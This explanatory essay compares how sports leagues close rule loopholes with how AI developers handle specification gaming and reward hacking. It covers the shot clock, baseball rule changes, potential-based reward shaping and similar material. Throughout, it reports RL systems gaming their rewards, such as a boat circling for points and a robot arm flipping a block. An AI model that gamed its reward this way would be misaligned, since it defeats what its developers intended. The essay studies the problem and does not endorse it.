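# Changing the Rules or Changing the Players: What Sports Leagues Show About Specification Gaming

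## Two ways to stop an optimizer from gaming its goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well under the stated rules of an activity while defeating its purpose. Pupils do it when they copy a classmate's homework, and sports clubs and artificial intelligence (AI) systems in training do it too. Whoever set the rules can rewrite them so that the behaviour no longer scores well, or try to change whoever exploits them. Sports leagues mostly rewrite the rules, since they have little power over how badly their clubs want to win, while AI developers can do either.

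National Basketball Association (NBA) teams could game the rules in the early 1950s because nothing limited how long a team could keep the ball. A team with a lead could hold it for ten minutes at a time, according to BackStory's *Buzzer Beater*, and the trailing team could do little except foul. Dolph Schayes, who played in those years, recalled in the Deseret News' *Shot clock invention celebrated* that games turned into "a march from one foul line to the other". In one 1953 game, his team took three shots in the whole fourth quarter. The best-known example is the Fort Wayne Pistons' 19–18 win over the Minneapolis Lakers on 22 November 1950. The Pistons were protecting a lead, according to BackStory, or trying to thwart the Lakers' star, George Mikan, according to MNopedia's *This Day in Minnesota History*. Either way, they broke no rule and won, and Schayes remembered the crowd booing.

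In the AI case, OpenAI trained a system in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

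The Pistons and the boat were both optimizers. An optimizer is anything that searches for ways to score higher under given rules, such as a club, an athlete or an AI system in training. The NBA and OpenAI were the rule-makers, who set the rules or rewards. Each had an intended goal, which was what it wanted from the activity. Each also left a loophole, a gap between that goal and what the rules scored that an optimizer could exploit. A fix is a change to the rules, rewards or environment meant to close a loophole.

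AI researchers usually define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). When the score is a training reward, they also call it reward hacking. In one example from the same source, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

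Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes such cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes, gives the common wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers often can't avoid the problem by rewarding the intended goal directly. Winning NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is so rare that a system rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Developers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring systems stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards winning.

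Krakovna and colleagues attribute all this to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds the block flip is working well, and a weaker one might have missed it and come closer to what the designers wanted. They conclude that getting the specification right can matter more as algorithms improve.

### The parts a rule-maker can change

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) sets out the standard formal version. At each time step the system is in some state $s$, say the positions of the boat and the targets, and takes an action $a$, such as steering left. A transition rule $P(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that this action leads to the new state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected payoff. In CoastRunners the payoff came straight from the score; in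 many other tasks it comes from a verifier, a program or model that judges the attempt and so decides the reward. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the learned rule by which the system chooses: the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that the policy improves over many passes through this loop of state, action and reward. An episode is one run from a starting state until something stops it. The environment is everything outside the system that the system acts on. For a boat, that means water, targets and rival boats, and for a system that writes software, it includes files,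 tools and network access.

Some invented numbers show why circling wins and what a rule-maker could do about it. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99. Suppose a circuit of the lagoon pays 3 points every ten steps, beginning at the first step, and that racing to the finish is worth 15 points after discounting. Circling for ever returns $3/(1-0.99^{10})$, or about 31, so the policy with the highest return circles. Each of the following changes reverses the order:

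- A bonus for finishing, worth 20 points after discounting, lifts the race to 35. This changes the reward.
- Targets that take fifty steps to reappear cut the value of circling to less than 8. This changes the transition rule.
- An episode that stops once the boat has gone 25 steps without progress leaves time for three payouts, worth about 8. This changes what ends an episode.
- Steering that cannot turn the boat back on itself rules the circle out altogether. This changes the available actions.

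The learning algorithm stays the same under all of these changes. Training it again with any one of them should produce a boat that races, unless another loophole gives more reward than racing.

Engineers work on these parts constantly. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, add the system's observations and starting states to the list, and say that most practitioners adjust such things and leave the RL algorithm alone. In their tests, a simulated humanoid trained with all of its engineers' choices in place reached a reward of 7,554. It reached 5,237 with a sparser reward, but only 705 without the rule that ends a failing episode early. The experiment tested how well the robot learned and did not examine gaming, but it suggests that the reward is not the only part that matters.

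A rule for ending a simulation early can also prevent behaviour that nobody anticipated. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Dharna and colleagues report that when one team removed this rule and searched for as many gaits as possible, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet rarely touching the ground.

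The other approach is to change the optimizer itself. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020), a review of ways to steer RL systems from outside, distinguishes "agent modification", which changes how a system decides or what it has already learned, from changes to states, actions, starting points and dynamics. A successful rule change also produces a different policy, because the system trains under the new rules. The two approaches differ in what happens if the loophole returns. If we restored the original lagoon and scoring and resumed training, a boat that had learned to race only because of a finishing bonus would probably drift back to circling. A changed optimizer, if anyone can build one, would keep racing even with the loophole open.

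*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, formalizes the rule-changing approach. An interested party can make only limited changes to the environment of an agent whose way of making decisions is fixed. The approach is meant for cases where nobody can redesign the agent, for instance because it is a person with their own preferences. A sports league similarly cannot redesign its clubs. Nor can the household user in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) redesign the machine, since that paper separates the user, who rearranges the environment, from the machine's designer. An AI developer can usually change both the environment and the agent. Zhang and colleagues start by assuming that the agent does not consider future rule changes when it acts, which is convenient for a simple learning system but doubtful for a football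 club.

### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the system earns it through legitimate play that doesn't achieve what the designers intended. The remedy is to change what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has too few constraints, and the system avoids the challenge by exploiting a glitch or an omission. The remedy is usually to repair the environment or to enforce a limit that the designers left unstated.

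Two episodes from the combat game StarCraft II illustrate the split between reward problems and environment problems, and show that the label depends partly on which fix the researchers choose. In the first, a reward problem, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some units regrow their shields, so the trained systems repeatedly let them recover and then hit them again. In the second, the systems learned to walk their troops out of the area they controlled, at which point the game's built-in computer player took over and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic, so Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environment problem. They add that the same behaviour would count as a reward problem if the researchers had instead penalized the handover.

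They classify CoastRunners as a case of flawed rewards, but they doubt the boat would have circled forever on a course without a lagoon, and they conclude that designers must examine the whole environment as well as the reward. Basketball's stall can also be classified in two ways. The NBA treated it as a missing constraint in 1954, when it gave teams 24 seconds to shoot. But the league could also have changed the reward, for example by giving clubs credit in the standings for points scored as well as games won. This helps rule-makers, because they can often fix a loophole in more than one place.

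### A league as a rule-maker

The parts of an RL problem carry over to a league with little forcing.

| Part | CoastRunners | A basketball league |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | OpenAI | The league |
| Optimizer | The system in training | A club |
| State | Positions of boat and targets | Score, time left, who has the ball |
| Actions | Steering and speed | Whatever the rules allow players to do |
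| Transition rule | Game physics, reappearing targets | Physics, and rules on who gets the ball next |
| Reward | Points for targets | Winning |
| End of an episode | The game stops | The final buzzer |
| Policy | Learned steering | Tactics |
| Intended goal | Finishing the race | A contest people will pay to watch |

The last row distinguishes a league from a referee. *Contest Theory and its Applications in Sports*, by Dietl, Franck and colleagues, starts its economic account of leagues from the same division between teams, which each try to maximize their winning percentage, and the league, which has a stake in how attractive the championship is. Organizers who run contests for profit therefore have reason to write rules that please spectators, as *Norms in Sports Contests* points out. A broadcaster at the 1955 NBA finals explained the new time limit to listeners by saying that the professionals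 believed paying customers would rather see a fast, high-scoring game than a battle for possession.

The National Football League (NFL), which runs professional American football, does such rule-writing every year. Its competition committee reviews video, drafts proposals and reports to the clubs, according to the NFL's *Competition Committee* page. Some of the proposals are worded as an RL engineer might word them. One item in the NFL's *2026 Playing Rules, Bylaw and Resolution Proposals* (2026) is meant to remove a team's "incentive" to deliberately kick the ball out of bounds when kicking off from the 50-yard line.

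Sports leagues are an imperfect analogy for ordinary RL training. A new NFL rule needs the votes of 24 of the 32 clubs, so the clubs, which are the optimizers here, have a large say in the rules that bind them. They also share the income if the sport stays watchable. A model in ordinary RL training has no comparable vote or stake.

Few people seem to have drawn the comparison at any length. The closest is *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, a post about cricket by A.H. on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. A.H. applies Goodhart's law to sport, arguing that a game is exciting when both sides try to win, but that sides that optimize only for winning settle on tactics that are effective but dull to watch, such as feigning injury in football or memorizing long openings in chess. A.H. argues that the "spirit of cricket", an unwritten sense of fair play, helps cricket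 resist this.

A fan of the New England Patriots replied that American football already solves this problem by changing the rules every year. In the fan's account, the Patriots think up an exploit and perhaps win a game with it. Everyone complains, although the play is legal, and if it is early in the season, some rivals copy it. Between seasons, the NFL decides that the play makes for worse television and changes the rules to eliminate it, and the cycle starts again. Another commenter saw the same pattern in Formula 1 and said fans often complain that the governing body closes loopholes too eagerly.

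This is thin evidence. The reply names no specific play and gives no counts, and a different commenter mentioned a Philadelphia Eagles tactic, in which teammates push the quarterback forward from behind, that the NFL had just decided to keep allowing. AI comes up only in passing, when a sceptic asks whether vague instructions could solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. But the cycle leads to the right question about fixes. A loop that returns to its start could mean that the league closes one loophole after another for good, or it could mean displacement, where gaming moves to another loophole after a fix instead of stopping.

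People hold roughly three views on what AI developers should do about specification gaming. Some think developers should do what sports leagues do and keep changing rewards and environments until the best way to score is the way they intended. Others agree with that approach but think human rule-makers are too slow, so they want AI systems to find and close the loopholes. A third group expects some loopholes to survive any amount of repair and wants developers to train systems not to exploit them.

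## The case for changing the rules: what sports leagues have achieved

Sports leagues have repeatedly made play better to watch without persuading anyone to care about anything besides winning. Those who favour changing the rules take this as their main evidence. They argue that clubs will always look for whatever wins, so a league should make good play the way to win. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, observe that some athletes might like to entertain but may see it as the administrators' job to reward entertaining play.

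People have made the same argument about long-range shooting in basketball. In the 2024–25 season, NBA teams were taking a record 42.3 percent of their shots from behind the three-point line, and the league's commissioner, Adam Silver, complained that analytics had players doing "seemingly unnatural things". Paine, in *When Did "The Nerds" Start Ruining Each Sport?*, replied that coaches have always steered players towards whatever scores points, and that if the game is suffering, the league should change the incentives. The economist Scott Sumner had similarly argued at Econlib in 2021 that it makes sense to change the rules occasionally when clubs find strategies that are effective but boring.

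### The shot clock

The NBA ended the stalling of the early 1950s with one number. Danny Biasone, who owned the Syracuse Nationals, and his general manager, Leo Ferris, proposed a limit on how long a team could hold the ball before shooting. They divided the length of a game by the shots they thought it should contain, 60 for each team:

$$\frac{48 \times 60 \text{ seconds}}{2 \times 60 \text{ shots}} = 24 \text{ seconds per shot}$$

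Accounts differ on where the figure of 60 shots came from. NCC News describes it as the league average, taken from the previous season's box scores. According to 99% Invisible's *Game Changer*, Biasone thought an exciting game needed 80 or more points a side, and found that a team took about 60 shots to score that many. Biasone himself, quoted in Bandera's *the 24 second shot clock*, said he looked up "the games I enjoyed", the ones without stalling. If he remembered correctly, he began with examples of the intended goal, measured one feature of them and made that feature compulsory.

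The shot clock took the average time between shots in the games Biasone liked and made it the maximum. Two teams that used every available second would still take roughly 120 shots between them, leaving aside turnovers and rebounds, which was about as many as in those games. A team with a lead still wanted to protect it, but could no longer do so by keeping the ball.

Before the league voted, Biasone tested the clock in a practice game in Syracuse. He invited officials to watch, and Dolph Schayes played, according to BackStory's *Segment from On the Clock*. Today I Found Out's *The Lowest Scoring Game in NBA History* (2013) adds that he tried the clock in exhibition games. It was first used in an official game on 30 October 1954, when the Rochester Royals beat the Boston Celtics 98–95. Average scoring rose 17 percent, from 79.5 points per team in the season before the clock to 93.1 in its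 first season. The NBA also limited team fouls that year, so the clock may not account for the whole increase.

### Baseball in 1969

By 1968, pitchers in Major League Baseball (MLB) had become too good. Batters got a hit in only 23.7 percent of their official attempts that year, a batting average of .237, and teams scored 3.42 runs a game. Carl Yastrzemski won the batting title in the American League, one of MLB's two leagues, with an average of .301, the lowest winning average on record.

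MLB responded that December by lowering the mound, the raised ground from which pitchers throw, from 15 inches to 10. It also shrank the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count against a batter who doesn't swing, by lowering the top from the batter's shoulders to the armpits and raising the bottom to the top of the knees. In 1969 the batting average rose to .248, and scoring rose 19 percent, to 4.07 runs a game.

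This success is less clear-cut than the shot clock's. MLB added four clubs in 1969, which gave jobs to pitchers who would otherwise have been in the minor leagues. The league was also undoing some of its own work. It had enlarged the strike zone in 1963, and scoring fell that year from 4.46 runs a game to 3.95.

The American League went further in 1973 with the designated hitter, who bats in place of the pitcher. Kendall and Lenten report that the league's batting averages were then consistently higher than those of the National League, where pitchers still had to bat. Because the two leagues were otherwise so similar, economists could also look for side effects. Several studies found that American League pitchers hit more batters with the ball, and pitchers who never bat do have less reason to fear retaliation.

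### Baseball in 2023

By 2022 the average nine-inning game lasted 3 hours and 4 minutes, and much of that time was idle. Wertheimer, in *Pro sports leagues should be more open to change*, blames data analysis for turning baseball into a game of strikeouts and home runs, with the ball in play for a fraction of the time it used to be. MLB introduced three main changes for 2023:

- A pitch clock gave the pitcher 15 seconds to start a throw with no runners on base and 20 seconds otherwise. A late pitcher conceded a ball and a late batter a strike. To stop pitchers from escaping the clock, MLB also limited how often they could step off the mound or throw to a base.
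- Two infielders had to stand on each side of second base, with their feet on the infield. This restricted the shift, in which clubs crowded fielders into the area where a particular batter usually hit the ball.
- The bases grew from 15 inches square to 18, which cut 4.5 inches from the distance a runner covered between first and second. Together with the limit on throws, this made it easier to steal a base, or advance while the pitcher is delivering the ball.

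MLB had already tried all of this in its minor leagues, where clubs develop young players and results matter less. In 2022, the pitch clock shortened minor-league games by about 25 minutes. In leagues that limited pitchers' throws to the bases, steal attempts rose from 2.23 a game in 2019 to 2.81 in 2022, and the success rate rose from 68 percent to 77 percent.

Major-league games shortened by almost exactly as much as games in the trials had. The average fell by 24 minutes in 2023, to 2 hours and 40 minutes, and was 2 hours and 38 minutes in 2025. Some of the other effects have lasted better than the rest. The last column here adds together the two leagues' figures from StatMuse, a sports statistics service, for about the first 77 games of each club's 2026 season.

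| | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 (part-season) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals per team per game | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Steal attempts that succeeded | 75.4% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Batting average | .243 | .248 | .244 |

Runners still steal about a third more bases than before the change, but they are caught almost as often as in 2022. Pitchers and catchers may have improved, or runners may now be trying steals they once judged too risky. The gain in batting average has almost disappeared. Paine also finds that the share of strikeouts, walks and home runs rose in the first year of the new rules and only dipped in 2024, so the rules did little to put more balls in play.

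Clubs began looking for ways around the rules before the 2023 season started. In a practice game that spring, Max Scherzer of the New York Mets got ready to throw before the batter had settled, then started his delivery the instant the clock allowed, and the umpire penalized him. The Boston Red Sox got around the limit on infielders by moving an outfielder to where the extra infielder used to stand. Pitchers also learned to use more of their 20 seconds, and games in September 2023 lasted about seven minutes longer than games in April. MLB cut the limit from 20 seconds to 18 for 2024.

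Ira Boudway of Bloomberg, quoted by FlowingData, credits the package of rule changes with shorter games, more steals and higher attendance, and recommends it to the NBA as a model. That is fair, but the rule that most directly affects the clock has worked best. Clubs can find few ways around a time limit, whereas batting averages depend on everything pitchers and fielders can think of to prevent hits.

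Famous successes could be a lucky sample, but *New rules, old habits* (Ricou, 2026) provides a wider check, using records from 101 leagues in seven sports. Each rule change he studied affected what it was meant to affect. Pitch clocks shortened games in all four baseball leagues tested. Five European ice hockey leagues cut overtime to three skaters a side, and the odds of settling a tied game before a shootout rose by a factor of 1.71. When basketball's world governing body moved the three-point line further out in 2010, the share of shots taken from behind it fell by about a tenth.

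The competitors seem to have changed little. When football competitions raised the limit on substitutions from three to five, Ricou found that the fourteen top leagues, ranked by how many substitutions they used, stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). The pattern was weaker in other sports, where leagues kept their order in four of eight tests, several of which were too small to detect much. Still, the football result is close to what this view would predict, which is that a new rule shifts everyone's behaviour but old habits persist.

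### How a league changes a rule

In most leagues, including the NFL, a small committee drafts rule changes and the clubs decide whether to adopt them. The NBA's competition committee makes recommendations to a board on which every club has a seat. MLB also gives players a vote. Its rules committee, set up under a 2022 labour agreement, has six members from the clubs, four players and one umpire. All four players voted against the pitch clock and the limits on the shift, but were outvoted.

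Football splits the power differently. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, consists of the four British associations, with one vote each, and the world governing body, FIFA, with four. A change needs six of the eight votes. Sometimes IFAB only permits a change, as it did with five substitutions in 2020, and each competition decides whether to adopt it. English Premier League clubs voted three times that year against allowing five substitutions, partly, as Ricou notes, because they feared the extra substitutions would favour clubs with deeper squads.

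The voting rule affects how often a sport changes its rules. Australian football once required a double majority to make a change, and its rule-makers passed 17 changes between 1974 and 1993. A new rules committee then made 51 in the next two decades, by Kendall and Lenten's count. The Australian Football League has kept changing the rules since, and its *Change to kick-in among five rule tweaks ahead of 2027 season* (2026) announced five more changes.

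Trials can stop a bad rule early. In 1987–88 an English league below the top divisions suspended the offside law at free kicks, so that attackers could stand as close to the goal as they liked. Kendall and Lenten report that attacking teams massed in front of the goal and kicked the ball into the crowd of players. The league dropped the experiment after a few weeks.

A promising trial doesn't guarantee adoption. In a football penalty shootout, two teams alternate kicks, and the team that goes first appears to have an advantage. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta proposed replacing the usual order, ABAB, with ABBA, the order used in a tennis tie-break. In experiments with professional players, the first team won 60 percent of shootouts under ABAB and 54 percent under ABBA. IFAB began trials of ABBA in 2017. The *Supplemental Appendix for "The Beautiful Dataset"* (Palacios-Huerta, 2025)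 reports that in 36 shootouts across FIFA tournaments and English football, the teams going first and second won 18 each. FIFA kept the old order anyway, and Palacios-Huerta could not discover why. The trial was also small. Even if the first team truly won 60 percent of the time, it would win 18 or fewer out of 36 about one time in seven.

### What leagues have on their side

The leagues that made successful changes have some advantages that other rule-makers may lack. One is that their rules are binding. A club that disliked the shot clock still had to play with it, and a pitcher who ignores the pitch clock immediately concedes a ball.

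The clubs' shared interest in a watchable sport also helps, but it was not enough in the Premier League when clubs expected a change to help their richer rivals. Wertheimer argues that this interest also weakens when business is good, because rich leagues with no competitors see little reason to risk a new rule, even one that fans would like. He contrasts them with the NBA, which adopted the three-point line after a rival league, the American Basketball Association, had shown that it was popular.

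Finally, play happens in public. Referees, opponents and thousands of spectators can see a team stall, and anyone with a box score can count shots. Leagues do much worse when the behaviour is hidden. Salary caps, which limit what clubs may spend on wages, depend on private contracts and accounts, and Kendall and Lenten remark that such a cap "is there to be cheated". In 2010 Australia's National Rugby League stripped the Melbourne Storm of two championships for exceeding its cap, one of them three years after the club had won it.

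### Barbados v Grenada

Critics of rule changes reply that every new rule gives teams something new to exploit. Their favourite example comes from qualifying for the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a football tournament. Yates explains in *Losing to Win* that the organizers wanted more exciting matches, so they ruled that none could end in a draw. Tied teams went to extra time, where the first goal won the match immediately and counted as two.

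Grenada, Barbados and Puerto Rico were in one group, and only the top team advanced. A win was worth three points, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams that were level on points. Before the last match, Grenada had three points and a goal difference of +2, while Barbados had no points and −1. If Barbados beat Grenada, both would have three points. A one-goal win would leave Barbados on 0 and Grenada on +1, so Grenada would go through. A two-goal win would leave Barbados on +1 and Grenada on 0, so Barbados would go through.

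| Minute | Score (Barbados first) | Who would advance | What the teams did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 83rd | 2–0 | Barbados | Barbados protected its lead |
| 83rd | 2–1 | Grenada | Barbados attacked again |
| 87th | 2–2 | Undecided: extra time | Grenada tried to score in either goal |
| 94th | 4–2 | Barbados | The match ended |

Barbados led 2–1 with three minutes left, but it needed to win by two goals and had little chance of scoring again. If the match were tied, it would go to thirty minutes of extra time, when one goal would count as two. So a Barbados defender and the goalkeeper passed the ball between them until the defender put it into their own net.

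Grenada's players soon realized that a goal in either net would let them advance, since they would go through with a 3–2 win or a 3–2 loss. They tried to score in both, and the Barbados players spread out to defend both ends. The score stayed at 2–2, and Barbados won with the first goal of extra time.

The double goal had seemed like a minor detail, and in most matches it would have been, because a team normally wants to win by any margin. In this match, it combined with the goal-difference rule to make a tie more valuable than a lead, although each rule was reasonable on its own. FIFA did not punish Barbados, which had been trying to qualify under the rules as written.

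### Three points for a win

The Caribbean case is striking but rare. Football leagues around the world provided a larger test when they raised the reward for a win from two points to three, leaving a draw at one and a loss at zero, to encourage attacking play.

Raising the value of a win from 2 points to 3 might encourage teams to attack, but it might also backfire. Suppose a match is tied near the end, and a team can either settle for a draw, worth 1 point, or attack and win with probability $q$ and lose otherwise. Under the old rule, attacking earned $2q$ points on average, so it was the better choice only if $q$ was above one half. Under the new rule, it earns $3q$, so it is better whenever $q$ is above one third. But a team already in front now loses two points instead of one if it concedes a late equalizer, which gives it more reason to protect its lead by defending or by fouling.

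Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, set out to measure both effects in Spanish football. A simple comparison of seasons before and after the change might pick up other trends, such as stricter referees. They therefore compared how the same teams behaved in a cup competition, where the reward for winning had not changed. If $L$ is some behaviour in the league, such as fouls per match, and $C$ is the same behaviour in the cup, the effect of the rule is

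$$(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

As a hypothetical example, if fouls rose by three a match in the league and by one in the cup, the estimate would be two extra fouls a match. This method assumes that, without the rule change, fouls would have changed by the same amount in both competitions.

Teams did attack more, but they also put substantially more effort into what Garicano and Palacios-Huerta call sabotage, meaning effort that spoils the opponent's play. The two effects cancelled out, with no net change in goals. Teams that were ahead added defenders, scored less and allowed fewer attempts. The change reduced attendance, although it was meant to please spectators. *The effect of incentives on sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons, 2010), a later study of the Spanish league, likewise found that teams in a winning position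 committed more offences that earned a red card.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed, but most of it suggests that the three-point rule had little effect. Hon and Parinduri looked for a jump in goals and decisive games when Germany's Bundesliga adopted the rule and found no evidence of one. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* covers 118,148 matches in 24 countries and reports only a slight fall in draws. By contrast, *Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on competition formats, cites work by Moschini that found significantly more goals and fewer draws. *Encouraging offensive play* (2025) cites a study in which the rule worked as expected in Italy, but also notes that the share of draws in Germany fluctuates too much to isolate the rule's effect there.

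The rule may have helped in some leagues, but if it had made football much more attacking, a sample of over 100,000 matches should have shown it clearly. The Spanish results suggest why no such effect appeared. The rule-makers rewarded winning, which teams can achieve by playing well or by stopping their opponents from playing well, and teams did more of both.

### Can leagues repair their own mistakes?

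Kendall and Lenten collect dozens of such cases. FIFA's "golden goal", which ended extra time as soon as either team scored, was meant to reduce the number of penalty shootouts. Teams became so afraid of conceding that extra-time scoring fell and shootouts increased. In 1999 the National Hockey League (NHL) began giving one point to a team that lost in overtime. A game that reached overtime was now worth three points in total instead of two, so tied teams played cautiously in the closing minutes to get there. More games went to overtime, and overtime itself became more exciting.

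Kendall and Lenten collected failures, so their examples can't be used to estimate how often rules fail, and they don't claim otherwise. Ricou's sample is wider, but checking whether a rule changed what it targeted would miss side effects such as the rise in fouling. Both findings can be true if rules usually have their intended effect and sometimes have unintended ones as well.

Supporters of rule changes answer that leagues can change a bad rule too. The Caribbean organizers scrapped the double goal after one tournament. FIFA dropped the golden goal after a milder version, the "silver goal", failed to improve matters. In Australian football, a 2006 change let defenders restart play faster after the ball crossed their own goal line. Kendall and Lenten believe this encouraged defenders to put the ball over the line deliberately, conceding one point each time. Hawthorn did so 11 times while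 winning the 2008 Grand Final, and the league restricted the tactic in 2009.

Organizers sometimes fix a rule before it does serious damage. In 2005 an injured tennis player, Justin Gimelstob, was ready to withdraw from his last qualifying match for Wimbledon. Officials suggested that he play at least one game, since the highest-ranked loser would get any place that opened up in the main draw. He lost and got in. Nobody accused him of serious wrongdoing, but the organizers saw that a player in his position had no reason to try. From 2006 the four highest-ranked losers drew lots, so if only one place opened up, the top-ranked loser's chance of getting it fell from 100 to 25 percent.

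*Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (2023) turns this reply into a procedure. It estimates what a win should be worth from how often wins and draws occur. Any new value changes how teams play, and therefore those frequencies, so no one can calculate the right value in advance. The paper recommends adjusting the value, watching the results and adjusting again. Data from games played under three points for a win suggest a value of five, so it proposes trying four first and waiting "a decade or so" before reassessing.

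That is slow, and it works only if the rule-maker notices the problem and wants to solve it. An economist had documented the effect of the NHL's overtime point long before Kendall and Lenten wrote, but the league still had the rule. UEFA, European football's governing body, had a flaw in its Europa League entry rules that could make a team better off losing a match than winning it. UEFA corrected the flaw from the 2015/16 season, according to *When UEFA rules had inspired unfair behavior on the field* (2018), but the same flaw then affected Champions League qualification from 2016/17 to 2018/19.

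Leagues have also punished competitors for exploiting gaps in the rules. In 1979 the English cricket team Somerset knew that only a heavy defeat could eliminate it from a tournament, so its captain ended the team's innings after one over and accepted a narrow loss. He had checked that this was legal. Cricket's administrators expelled Somerset by 17 votes to 1 for acting against the spirit of the game. FIFA banned an Indonesian player from international football for life after he deliberately scored an own goal in 1998 to avoid a harder opponent. When a gap in the rules embarrassed the authorities badly enough, they demanded that players care about more than their own advantage.

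To catch such gaps earlier, Kendall and Lenten suggest that governing bodies publish proposed rules, invite academics to look for loopholes and run simulations before the rules take effect, although they doubt that testing would reveal every problem. Repealing a rule comes too late for anyone who has already lost because of it. The Caribbean organizers abolished the double goal, but Barbados kept its place in the tournament.

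## The case for changing the rules: reward and environment design in reinforcement learning

AI developers can undo a bad rule more easily than a league can. If a new reward turns out to encourage the wrong behaviour, they can discard the trained system, correct the reward and train another, without any team having lost its place in a tournament. People who favour changing the rules therefore have reason to expect more from it in reinforcement learning than in sport. Some mathematical results also support their case, including a proof that one kind of added reward never changes which policy is best.

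### Bonuses that cancel out

When the main reward is too rare to learn from, as in NetHack, engineers often add smaller ones, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried it on a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

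Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer. If the robot gets a bonus for reaching the ball, it may earn more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. If the engineer adds 3 points for every move to the right, towards the goal, a move between positions earns 2 points when it goes right and still loses 1 when it goes left. A rider can then shuttle back and forth, gaining 1 point per round trip, without ever reaching the goal.

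Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to pay the change in potential on each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential works like height on a hill, where the rider earns points for climbing and loses them for coming back down. Klassen's example has no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

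| | No bonus | 3 points for each move right | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Round trip | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| First position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

The two bonuses give the same points to a rider who goes straight to the goal. They differ only when a rider turns back, because the potential-based bonus then subtracts the 3 points.

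The same cancellation happens on any route. Over $n$ steps, starting in state $s_1$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{n}\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. What remains is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which does not depend on what the system does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

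Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may make a poor policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

A good potential estimates how much reward the system can still expect from each state. In one of the 1999 experiments, a system crossed a grid, losing 1 point per step, and its moves went in the chosen direction at least 80 percent of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its estimates. The bonuses therefore guide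 the learner's search without changing its goal.

### Why the theorem cannot fix a bad reward

This guarantee means that potential-based shaping cannot close a loophole, because a fix has to change which policy scores best. In the earlier CoastRunners example, adding any potential would shift the returns from circling and racing by the same amount and leave circling 16 points ahead. The finishing bonus reversed the order only because it was not potential-based.

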